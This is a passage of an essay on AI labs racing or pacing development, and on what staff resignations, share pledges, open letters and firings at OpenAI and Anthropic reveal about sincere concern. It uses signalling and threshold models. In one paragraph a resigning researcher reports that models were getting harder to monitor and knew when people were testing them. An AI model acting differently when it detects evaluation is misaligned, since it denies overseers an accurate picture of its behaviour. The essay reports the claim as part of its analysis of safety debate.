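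| Danger of racing | What self-interested firms do | Effect of one firm's pledge to pace |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Race | The firm falls behind, and its rival races on |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other | Can help if the rival responds in kind |
| Above 1 | Pace | The firm would want to pace anyway |

In the middle row, both firms would be better off pacing but may still race. In one example, the danger is 0.9 and a firm has a small lead over a rival that always races. The leader would earn about 1.5% less by pacing until the rival catches up than by racing straight away, so it races. If the rival were willing to pace after catching up, the same slowdown could lead both firms to keep pacing.

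In this middle range, the firms can sustain pacing if each promises to race if the other does. An unconditional pledge would remove that threat. If the danger never rises above 1, the rival of a firm that has made such a pledge gains 1 by racing and risks less than that, so it races. A competitor clause that makes this threat can therefore make restraint more stable, even though clauses that let a lab follow its least careful rival tend to make every lab less careful.

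The threat works only if the firms notice cheating in time, so it depends on the lag between internal progress and deployment. If the safe level rises at half of full speed, a six-month lag would let a cheating firm gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival responded. The rival could then race too, but it might never catch up.

When the danger of racing is between the lower and upper cutoffs, the firms can keep an agreed pace only if the lag is below some limit, which depends on the danger and on how much profit a lead brings. Above the upper cutoff, they can keep the pace whatever the lag, because a firm that cheated would endanger itself too much. Below the lower cutoff, the agreement fails however open the firms are.

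Anthropic's unilateral promise to admit embedded evaluators would let rivals learn of its progress sooner if the evaluators reported it to them. OpenAI could then slow down with less fear that Anthropic was secretly pulling ahead. Anthropic would have no such assurance about OpenAI until OpenAI admitted evaluators too, and neither would learn anything about a third lab that had made no promise.

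## What individual staff show by leaving, staying or giving up money

Embedded evaluators are new and few, but every lab already employs people who know how careful it is. Anthropic alone has 5,300 employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Confidentiality agreements stop most of them from publishing what they know. Outsiders can still see whether they leave, stay or give up money, and can ask whether someone who didn't believe the warnings would have done the same.

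### What each act costs

Labs pay researchers largely in shares that "vest", or become the employee's property, after an agreed period of work. An employee who leaves loses any unvested shares but normally keeps those that have vested.

| Act | What the person gives up | Who could do it without believing in the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Resigning after shares vest | Future pay and shares | Someone who is already rich, or has another job waiting |
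| Resigning before shares vest | The same, plus shares that were nearly theirs | Someone about to lose the job anyway, or with plenty of shares from an earlier one |
| Risking vested shares in order to speak | Money already earned | Someone who expects the company to back down |
| Pledging to donate shares | Nothing until the money moves | Almost anyone, if nobody checks later |
| Criticising the lab while working there | Perhaps promotion, colleagues' trust or the job | Someone whose employer doesn't mind |
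| Refusing a rival's pay offer | The difference between the two packages | Someone who expects their own lab's shares to do better |

The amount of money an employee gives up is a poor guide to how much the act reveals about their commitment. Suppose two employees each give up shares worth $1.7 million, which make up 85% of one employee's wealth and 8.5% of the other's. Economists often assume that doubling someone's wealth adds the same amount to their wellbeing whatever they start with. On that assumption, the poorer employee loses about 21 times as much wellbeing. Outsiders seldom know enough about a researcher's finances to make this comparison.

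When staff refuse a pay offer, commitment is especially easy to confuse with self-interest. In the summer of 2025, when Meta was recruiting for a new AI group, Altman said on a podcast that it had offered his staff $100 million signing bonuses and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Several OpenAI researchers moved to Meta within weeks, and one of them called the $100 million figure fake news. Amodei said that some of Anthropic's staff wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg. Employers like to publicise such refusals because they suggest that staff believe in the company.

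Staff might also turn down offers because they expect their shares to rise. A researcher with Anthropic shares worth 30 can refuse 100 from Meta without expecting to lose money if she thinks the shares will rise fourfold. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's valuation had been $183 billion before its latest fundraising talks. When it listed in November, it was valued at $1.5 trillion, about eight times as much. Employees who turned down Meta got the same reward whether they acted out of conviction or to keep their shares, so their refusal doesn't show which motive they had.

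A refusal can also be temporary. In 2025, Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, turned down a Meta package that the Wall Street Journal reported was worth up to $1.5 billion, a description Meta disputed. He joined Meta that October.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and the non-disparagement clause

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, when he resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or tell anyone that this promise existed. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested.

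Kokotajlo refused, explaining that he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity probably came to at least 85% of his family's net worth, and the New York Times later valued it at about $1.7 million.

OpenAI had accidentally given Kokotajlo an unusually good way to show that he was sincere. An employee who resigns after vesting normally gives up only future earnings, but under the clause he also had to give up money to remain free to speak, which only someone who valued that freedom very highly would do. An insincere person might have refused to sign if he expected OpenAI to back down, or expected fame to make up for the loss. Neither was likely in April 2024, when the clause was still secret and Kokotajlo was little known outside the field.

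Kelsey Piper made the clause public on 17 May in her Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024). Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. Within a week of Piper's article, OpenAI was releasing most former staff from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

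Kokotajlo seems to deserve some credit for this, since OpenAI withdrew the terms he had refused, but Piper and Jan Leike also contributed. Piper had obtained the documents, and Leike's public resignation that same week meant that reporters were already asking why people were leaving. Kokotajlo then joined other current and former staff in an open letter on the right to warn the public, and later founded the AI Futures Project, whose scenarios Gan used in his model.

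If OpenAI has kept to its new policy since the reversal, employees who resign can criticise the company and keep their vested shares. That is much fairer to them, but because they no longer risk losing money by speaking out, it is harder for them than for earlier leavers to show that they mean the criticism.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had worked on pretraining for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought Anthropic's staff had taken the stakes to heart, unlike OpenAI's, but were locked in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

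Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' shares there start to vest after six. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. By then his post had more than 115 million views. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested.

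By resigning when he did, Coxon missed a listing that made most of his former colleagues multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). If he had waited two months, he could have made the same announcement while owning some Anthropic shares. An opportunist would probably have waited, unless he thought the July hacks had made September an especially good time to get attention.

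His claims were narrower than the headlines. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he was frightened, but weaker evidence of wrongdoing at Anthropic, since he didn't claim to have seen any.

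Two senior colleagues who stayed largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that employees in more senior roles were more concerned.

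Hubinger and Marks took a risk by writing this while their employer was preparing to go public. The risk may have been modest, because Anthropic's reputation rests partly on being open about danger, and an employee who confirms that the danger is real is repeating much of what the chief executive says. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan is stronger evidence of his candour, because it could embarrass Anthropic in front of investors, regulators and recruits, and a researcher who only wanted to please his employer would have left it out.

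### "Blood money"

Coxon still held shares in OpenAI. On 9 November, at Stanford University, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him why he hadn't given them up to take the moral high ground. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered. "I agree, it's blood money." NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he then said more seriously that he would donate the money if he thought for a moment that it would change anything. When Reich pressed him, Coxon suggested that he could also stop asking the question, and agreed that this was a dodge.

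After days of ridicule on social media, Coxon changed his mind. He told AFP that he had committed to giving all the proceeds of his shares to AI safety organisations. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) notes that he did not name the organisations. He also had not disclosed how many shares he held or what they were worth. Press accounts mention no date for the gift and no contract obliging him to make it.

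He may not be able to give the shares away whenever he likes, because OpenAI is not yet listed and has controlled when staff can donate. In November 2025 it reopened a donation programme, about 18 months after first telling staff to expect one, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025). In Fearon's terms, Coxon has tied his hands but not yet sunk any costs. The promise still has some force, because after the exchange at Stanford people would remind him of it. He could strengthen it by naming the recipients and signing something binding. He hopes to work for a nonprofit, perhaps on AI safety, and a gift to his own future employer would be less of a sacrifice. Naming the recipients would settle whether he plans to make one.

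Reich's question was about credibility, but Coxon's OpenAI shares cast less doubt on his warning than they seem to. If he persuades governments to slow OpenAI down, his shares will probably lose value, so he was arguing against his own financial interest. A cynic could reply that warnings advertise how powerful the technology is, or that Coxon stood to gain from damaging OpenAI's main competitor, though the second charge is hard to square with a post that attacked both companies. The shares matter more for judging what he gave up by leaving Anthropic. If they were worth nine times the Anthropic shares he forfeited, he lost a tenth of his combined holdings, whereas without them he would have lost all of his holdings.

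It is hard to say what else Coxon changed. Amodei's essay on pacing came four days after Coxon's post, but both labs had already paused some of their training in August, after the July hacks. Coxon said at Stanford that labs voice insincere support for slowing down so that their employees don't leave en masse. If he is right, his resignation could have made managers fear that more would follow, but nobody outside the labs has shown that it did.

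### Promises to give the money away

Giving away shares was already common at Anthropic. Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026) reports that in 2010, as a student, Amodei signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate 10% of his income throughout his working life. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees, including two other founders, among the pledge's nearly 11,500 signatories.

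| Who | When | What they promised | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 2010 | 10% of his income | Which causes receive it |
| Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan | 2015 | 99% of their Facebook shares | The money goes through a company they set up, not a charity |
| Sam Altman | May 2024 | More than half of his wealth | Timing and recipients |
| Anthropic's seven founders | January 2026 | 80% of their wealth, later stated as 80% of their Anthropic shares | Timing and recipients |
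| Jacob Coxon | November 2026 | All the proceeds of his shares | Timing and recipients |

Altman made his promise through the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett founded in 2010 for very rich people (Pollard, 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pledges to donate most of his wealth*). The percentages promised have not risen steadily, since Zuckerberg and Chan made the largest of the billionaires' promises more than a decade ago.

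The Anthropic founders' pledge was worth nearly $80 billion in October, when their shares were worth about $99 billion at the last private price, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Four weeks later, the offering price had raised the pledge's value to $112 billion, though the founders had not promised anything more. The pledge creates no legal obligation, and the headline of Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*, comes from the prospectus's description of it.

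Even if the founders fulfil the pledge in full, they will keep shares worth about $28 billion at the offering price, an average of $4 billion each. They can also keep control of Anthropic. A founder who keeps 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing can still help decide how the founders' joint 50.1% of the votes is cast, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. So the pledge shows little about how the founders would act if safety threatened their power over the company. Amodei presented it in January mainly as a response to inequality, and it is better evidence of their commitment on that issue.

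Ordinary employees can donate shares through a scheme in which Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one they give. Infobae reports that about half the workforce takes part. At the maximum rate, an employee who gives $100 sends $400 to charity. A purely selfish employee would still lose $100 by joining, so the match doesn't reduce the loss from faking generosity. But it means employees need only value a dollar for charity at 25 cents of their own money to give, rather than at a full dollar. The match therefore raises far more money but makes each gift weaker evidence of how much the giver cares.

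Many staff can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, KSL reports, so we can't yet tell whether they will keep these promises. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit last year so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, according to their spokesperson.

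Anthropic as a company also promised 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund in October. Together with the founders' and employees' pledges, this would direct about a fifth of its stock to public purposes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). Musk responded within a day by promising to give about $11 billion in SpaceX shares directly to "every kid in America", but he gave no details of how. In Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Phil Buchanan of the Center for Effective Philanthropy welcomed Anthropic's fund but said he wouldn't get too excited until he saw evidence of what was happening, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus accused the company of "playing games".

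Generosity doesn't prove that someone is careful or honest at work. Sam Bankman-Fried was one of the best-known donors to effective altruism, the movement that grew up around the Oxford pledge, and he is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud.

### Why groups ask for sacrifice

In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion* (2009), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that audiences look for sacrifice because language made it easy to pass on beliefs that the speaker didn't hold. Learners could protect themselves by giving more weight to "credibility enhancing displays", acts that a person would be unlikely to perform without holding the belief. For example, someone's claim that a strange mushroom is safe is more credible if they eat it themselves.

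To many critics, lab employees who warn of extinction but keep building AI seem not to believe their own warnings. This is unfair to employees who stay because they think their work makes a disaster less likely. But it explains why Coxon's resignation reached so many people, even though his colleagues had held the opinions in his post for years.

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter, in *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968), compared 30 American utopian communities founded between 1780 and 1860. The nine that lasted at least 25 years had more often required members to give things up, such as alcohol or sex. Kanter thought that people who give something up for a group come to value the group more, to justify the sacrifice to themselves. Staw explains escalating investment in much the same way.

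The economist Laurence Iannaccone's explanation in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992) doesn't require anyone's feelings to change. Strict rules put off people who would enjoy a group's benefits without contributing. They also make life outside the group less attractive, so the members who remain put more into the group. The screening works like Spence's threshold, except that the group sets the threshold to protect itself from free riders.

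Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested the connection in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), using records of 83 nineteenth-century American communes, 30 religious and 53 secular. They counted the costly requirements each commune imposed, such as restrictions on food, dress and contact with outsiders. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but among secular communes the number made no detectable difference. The study can't fully separate cause from effect, since a commune that lasts for decades has more time to add rules. Still, it suggests that a secular group can't become cohesive just by demanding more of its members, who may also have to regard the demands as sacred.

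A lab is not much like a commune, because it pays people handsomely to join. The wider community of people worried about AI is more like one, since it has little money to offer most members and has to decide whom to trust. Iannaccone's argument also implies that overly strict rules can drive away committed people along with the free riders. If the community trusted only former employees who had given away every share, it might hear from very few of them.

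Talk can escalate as well. In *Moral Grandstanding* (2016), the philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke describe people who contribute to a moral discussion partly to impress others with how good they are. One result is "ramping up", in which each speaker makes a stronger claim than the last. One person says a politician deserves a reprimand, the next that she should resign, and a third that she belongs in prison. The claims can get stronger without any new information about what she did, because each speaker is trying to look at least as concerned about justice as the one before.

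The exchange after Coxon's post doesn't look much like staff competing to sound the most frightened. Coxon wrote that AI builders believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger made the claim more measured by giving a longer period and a probability of more than 10%, and by saying something kind about his employer. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher put a similar chance, 10%, on a catastrophe from losing control of AI. The comparison is rough because the respondents were not mainly lab safety staff and the questions differed. But if staff were competing in this way, we would expect the numbers to have climbed further in four years.

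### Has the price of seeming sincere gone up?

The amount of money at stake has certainly grown. Investors valued OpenAI at about $86 billion in early 2024 and $1.25 trillion in November 2026. If OpenAI had issued no new shares in between, equity worth $1.7 million when Kokotajlo risked it would now be worth nearly $25 million. If an employee did the same thing now, headlines would give a much larger figure, although audiences hadn't asked for a bigger sacrifice and the employee might not feel the loss more.

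There are some signs that audiences now judge similar sacrifices more strictly than before. After OpenAI backed down, Kokotajlo's equity doesn't seem to have done lasting damage to his reputation for sincerity. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, but two months later an interviewer asked him about his OpenAI shares. Mills also ranked his resignation above earlier ones by who had left before vesting. Two cases can't establish a trend, though, and Coxon's answer at Stanford would have drawn ridicule in any year.

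Staff may be giving up more because they have learned that AI is more dangerous. Marks said that senior employees worry more, which fits this explanation, since they tend to see more of what the models can do. But they also tend to be richer and harder to dismiss, so they risk less by voicing their worries.

Anonymous surveys would help to tell these explanations apart, because respondents have nobody to impress. If staff had learned of greater danger, their private estimates of it should rise along with their public ones. If the only change were that staff had to say or give up more to be seen as committed, public statements and sacrifices would grow while private estimates stayed the same. The surveys would have to ask the same teams the same questions every year, and report separately on staff who work with unreleased models.

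The timing of resignations would also help show why staff leave. If resignations rose first on the teams testing a new model, and elsewhere in the company only as the results spread, that would suggest staff were responding to new information. If resignations followed a colleague's widely praised sacrifice, and came equally from teams that had seen nothing new, imitation would be the better explanation. Quiet resignations are particularly useful evidence, because someone who forfeits shares without telling the public isn't doing it for public praise.

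Coxon's own conduct fits both explanations at different times. The reasons he gave for resigning were about danger. He said that models were getting harder to monitor and knew when people were testing them, and he cited the pressure to win. His pledge to donate came days after an audience laughed at him for keeping the money, and he cited no new fact about AI as the reason. He may have thought it over and decided that Reich was right. But it looks as if the audience wanted a larger sacrifice and he agreed to make it.

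### Leaving or staying

Coxon isn't sure he should have left. He said at Stanford that he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he might go back to a lab. Ten days later he told AFP that there was probably not enough time for safety research and that only political action would slow the companies down.

The case for staying is strongest for people who already work on safety. If a lab has 20 researchers who would object to a reckless release and 10 of them resign, the other 10 will find it harder to win the argument. The lab may replace those who left with people who worry less. Those who leave also lose access to new models, so their warnings go out of date. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so these reasons apply less to him unless he would have changed jobs within the company.

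The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, which deprives it of its best internal critics. But managers listen to critics partly because those critics might leave. If Coxon is right that labs fear a mass exodus, worried employees have the most influence while they still work there but could credibly leave, and much less if they would stay whatever happened.

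Hirschman also saw how easily people persuade themselves to stay, as did American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign because each could believe that things would be worse without him. A lab employee with shares about to vest has an even stronger incentive to believe this. The argument may still be true, and we can't tell how much good a particular person is doing inside a lab from how convenient the argument is for them.

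For the same reason, an outsider can learn very little from the fact that someone stays and says nothing. Suppose 60% of a lab's staff are seriously worried about its conduct. In a given year, 5% of the worried staff speak out, and so do 1% of the others, for attention or out of a grudge. If an employee speaks out, the chance that he or she is really worried rises from 60% to 88%. If an employee stays silent, it falls only to 59%. (The numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever speaking out is rare.)

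People stay silent for many reasons besides indifference. They may have a family to support, hold a visa that depends on the job, or be arguing with their managers in private. Until May 2024, some former OpenAI employees stayed silent because they had signed a promise not to criticise the company, not because they approved of it, and they couldn't explain why they were silent.

An employee who wants to stay without fooling herself could write down now what would make her resign, and show it to a few people she trusts. Outsiders would learn nothing from this at first. But if those things happened and she found a reason to stay anyway, the people she had shown it to could ask her about it.

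## How staff commitments spread through a workforce

Many employees who worry about their lab don't want to be the first to say so in public, but would if enough colleagues already had. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this kind of behavior in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who have to join a protest before that person will.

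### One changed threshold

In a hypothetical lab of 100 employees, each has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many colleagues must be protesting before they join. The employee with threshold 0 starts protesting alone. The employee with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the employee with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting.

A second lab is identical, except that the employee with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead. The first employee protests and nobody joins, because everyone else will protest only after at least two others have.

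| Employees already protesting | Employees willing to protest at the first lab | Employees willing to protest at the second lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |

A protest stops growing when everyone willing to join at its current size has already joined. At the second lab, it stops at one person. But if one more employee joined for an unrelated reason, there would be two protesters, and everyone else would follow.

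The average threshold is 49.5 at the first lab and 49.51 at the second, so a survey of attitudes would find almost no difference between them. A reporter who counted protesters would think that everyone at the first lab was unhappy and only one person at the second was. A small protest is therefore weak evidence that few people care, and a large one is weak evidence that everyone cares a lot, since the employee with threshold 99 may have joined only to avoid being the one person who hadn't. Early joiners reveal more about their own opinions than late ones do, because they had few others to hide among.

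In the model, everybody can see the running total and all colleagues have equal influence. Real employees know about only some of their colleagues' decisions, and a chief scientist's name probably influences them more than a stranger's. Organisers can also collect names privately and publish them all together, which hides the order in which people joined.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" seem to have collected signatures before publishing the letter. Bloomberg reported that it was circulating before its release on 28 July 2026, when it had more than 1,100 signatures. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, since no lab felt able to slow down alone.

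The employees who signed the letter asked for the means to slow AI development later, not for an immediate slowdown. This distinction probably explains much of the letter's support, because someone who thought AI was moving at the right speed could still sign. The headline of ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) omits the distinction.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list that day and counted 1,134 signers, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 were anonymous. The next day thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the total at 1,224. The software developer Simon Willison gave 1,324 by 2 August. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, later wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed, in a post that thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, described in October as recent.

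About four-fifths of those 1,386 people were on the list on the first day, and growth had nearly stopped within a week. Most names would have come later if employees had joined mainly because they saw the published count and decided it was safe. The organisers may have already shown hesitant colleagues who else was signing, or they may have asked the people most likely to agree. Many employees may never have been asked, and a signature gets less attention once the news has moved on, so the slowdown doesn't show that the organisers had found everyone who was worried.

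| Company | Signers in the copy of 28 July | Share of staff that evening | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Endorsed the letter |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Endorsed the idea of developing such tools |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | No immediate comment |
| Meta | 62 | Not calculated | Declined to comment |

The percentages come from Andrew Trask, an AI researcher whom thezvi quotes, and use slightly later counts of signers and LinkedIn's staff figures. Trask's overall figure for the first three companies was 4%. Wang guessed 8–10% of all frontier lab employees, which would imply a total of only about 14,000 to 17,000 staff. Trask counted more than 26,000 at three companies alone, so she was probably thinking of a narrower group. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how many employees are worried, because recruitment seems to have concentrated on senior people.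 thezvi also found xAI conspicuously missing.

The signers didn't all want the same thing. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight a permanent pause. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder to find.

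Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the wording was far too soft. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean the recent hacks to one reader and the end of humanity to another. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because fewer people would have signed a blunter statement. In Granovetter's terms, vague wording lowers everyone's threshold for signing. It also means outsiders can't tell how many signers would support an actual slowdown.

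The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports other objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Critics also alleged regulatory capture. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the signers, "It is their company. They could just stop." That challenge is fair to Dario Amodei, who signed as Anthropic's chief executive, but much less fair to a junior engineer, who can stop only her own work.

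### When the employer approves

An employee risks less by signing a letter that her employer supports. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed this letter, and ABC11 reports that on the day it came out, Sam Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". A signature from an employee of either company therefore shows little about whether she would defy management.

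As an invented example, suppose half of a lab's staff are seriously worried about AI. If the company disapproves of a letter, 5% of the worried staff and 0.5% of the others sign it. If the company approves, 20% of the worried staff and 10% of the others sign. Approval therefore produces four times as many worried signers, but 20 times as many who aren't worried. A signature raises the chance that a particular employee is worried from 50% to 91% if the company disapproves, but only to 67% if it approves.

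By this reasoning, each of the 62 signatures from Meta may be better evidence of worry than each of the 533 from Anthropic. On the day the letter appeared, Mark Zuckerberg described the rival labs' talk about AI as "overwhelmingly filled with doom". But Meta's chief scientist signed, which made signing somewhat safer for more junior staff.

Employees had much less protection when they published the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, helped organise it. According to The Hill, the 13 signers were current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and six of them were anonymous. They wanted labs to stop using agreements that prevent criticism of risks and to tolerate open criticism. Engadget reports that they also asked for protection against retaliation and an anonymous way to alert regulators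 and the public.

The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) reports that several current OpenAI employees signed a letter anonymously because they feared retaliation. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, but it did not endorse the letter.

The 2024 letter got about a hundredth as many signatures as the later one, but each was probably better evidence of conviction, because the signers were criticising their employers' treatment of staff and many had worked for a company whose exit agreements put their shares at risk. The later letter's request was milder and directed at someone other than the signers' employers, and two employers supported it, so the difference in signatures can't show that concern grew a hundredfold in two years.

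Signing still carried risks in 2026. Anonymous signers made up 24% of the July list, down from 46% in 2024. Some of July's anonymous signers worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed under his own name. They may have worried about future employers, strangers online or a change in Anthropic's attitude. Jacob Coxon signed by name about six weeks before he resigned.

A signature that carries little risk can still influence what colleagues do next. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. An OpenAI employee who had thought five colleagues shared her worries could now see hundreds of signatures from her company. She still didn't know how many of those people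 would risk their jobs.

### A cancelled donation

OpenAI's staff pressured their management in a dispute about politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, an AI-focused super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections), and planned to give another $25 million.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports, citing a single OpenAI employee, that staff pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, at a tense meeting in May 2026 to clarify the company's relationship with the political group Leading the Future. On 1 June OpenAI published a statement saying that no outside political group spoke for it and criticising Leading the Future's tactics. Two researchers, Jason Wolfe and Shantanu Jain, welcomed the statement under their own names.

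The matter remained in dispute after the statement. The director of an affiliated group had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders, but OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money.

By early October the Brockmans had cancelled the second donation. Lovely (2026) drew on internal Slack messages in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* and credited the employees. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports Brockman's explanation that the group had become a "distraction" at OpenAI. The two accounts are compatible, because a president's private donation is unlikely to distract a company unless its staff keep complaining about it.

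The employees won a real concession, apparently without anyone having to resign. But it was easy for the company to make, because it didn't delay a model or lose OpenAI any customers. The Brockmans kept $25 million they had planned to spend, though the first $25 million had already gone. The episode shows that staff can change what an executive does with his own money, but that takes much less influence than changing when OpenAI trains its next model.

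### Three dismissals

Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. A post that thezvi quotes describes them as central to "Pacing the Frontier" and to the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They protested in an open letter on 8 October. The two sides disagree about the reason for the firings.

OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three fired safety researchers had described. The company did not say what the further breach was. The research leaders also denied that OpenAI has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces their full statement.

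Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the group that investigated the attack. He said managers told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang told those still at OpenAI that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

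Outsiders can't resolve this without seeing what the three shared. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it can't publish, but a company looking for a pretext would describe its reason in much the same way. Later protests depend more on what the remaining staff believe. Someone who thinks speaking out carries a 10% risk of dismissal will want more colleagues to join them than an employee who puts the risk at 1%.

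Dismissals can also remove the people who would have protested first. If Granovetter's first lab fires the employee with threshold 0, nobody protests, although the other 99 would still join a large enough protest. If it fires the employee with threshold 50 instead, the protest stops at 50 people. The lab's reason for the dismissal doesn't change either result. thezvi noted that OpenAI's current staff had not commented publicly on the affair. They may have been frightened, satisfied with the company's explanation, or waiting for more facts.

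### What anonymous staff told Axios

On 24 November Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their companies' unreleased models were becoming too powerful to release safely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says some thought the problem could be fixed and others wanted training to stop. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* adds that several employees thought executives were "out of touch" with the danger and would choose profit over safety.

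Axios relied on more than two dozen sources, but IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that the Axios report named none of the employees and included no response from executives to the specific charge about profit. On safety in general, OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even when that was costly.

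Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, attributes these worries to "rank-and-file employees", but the article can't show how common they are. Trask counts about 16,000 staff at the two companies, and unhappy employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The account credibly describes what some insiders think, because others have said similar things under their own names. Before OpenAI fired him, for example, Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans.

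More than a thousand people had signed a mild request in July, while a few dozen anonymously described much sharper disagreements in November. We would expect fewer people to make the riskier statement, so the change doesn't require anyone to have become more radical in between. Anonymous complaints in the press also do little to start a cascade, since a hesitant employee can't tell whether the sources include anyone she knows.

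### The conditional pledge

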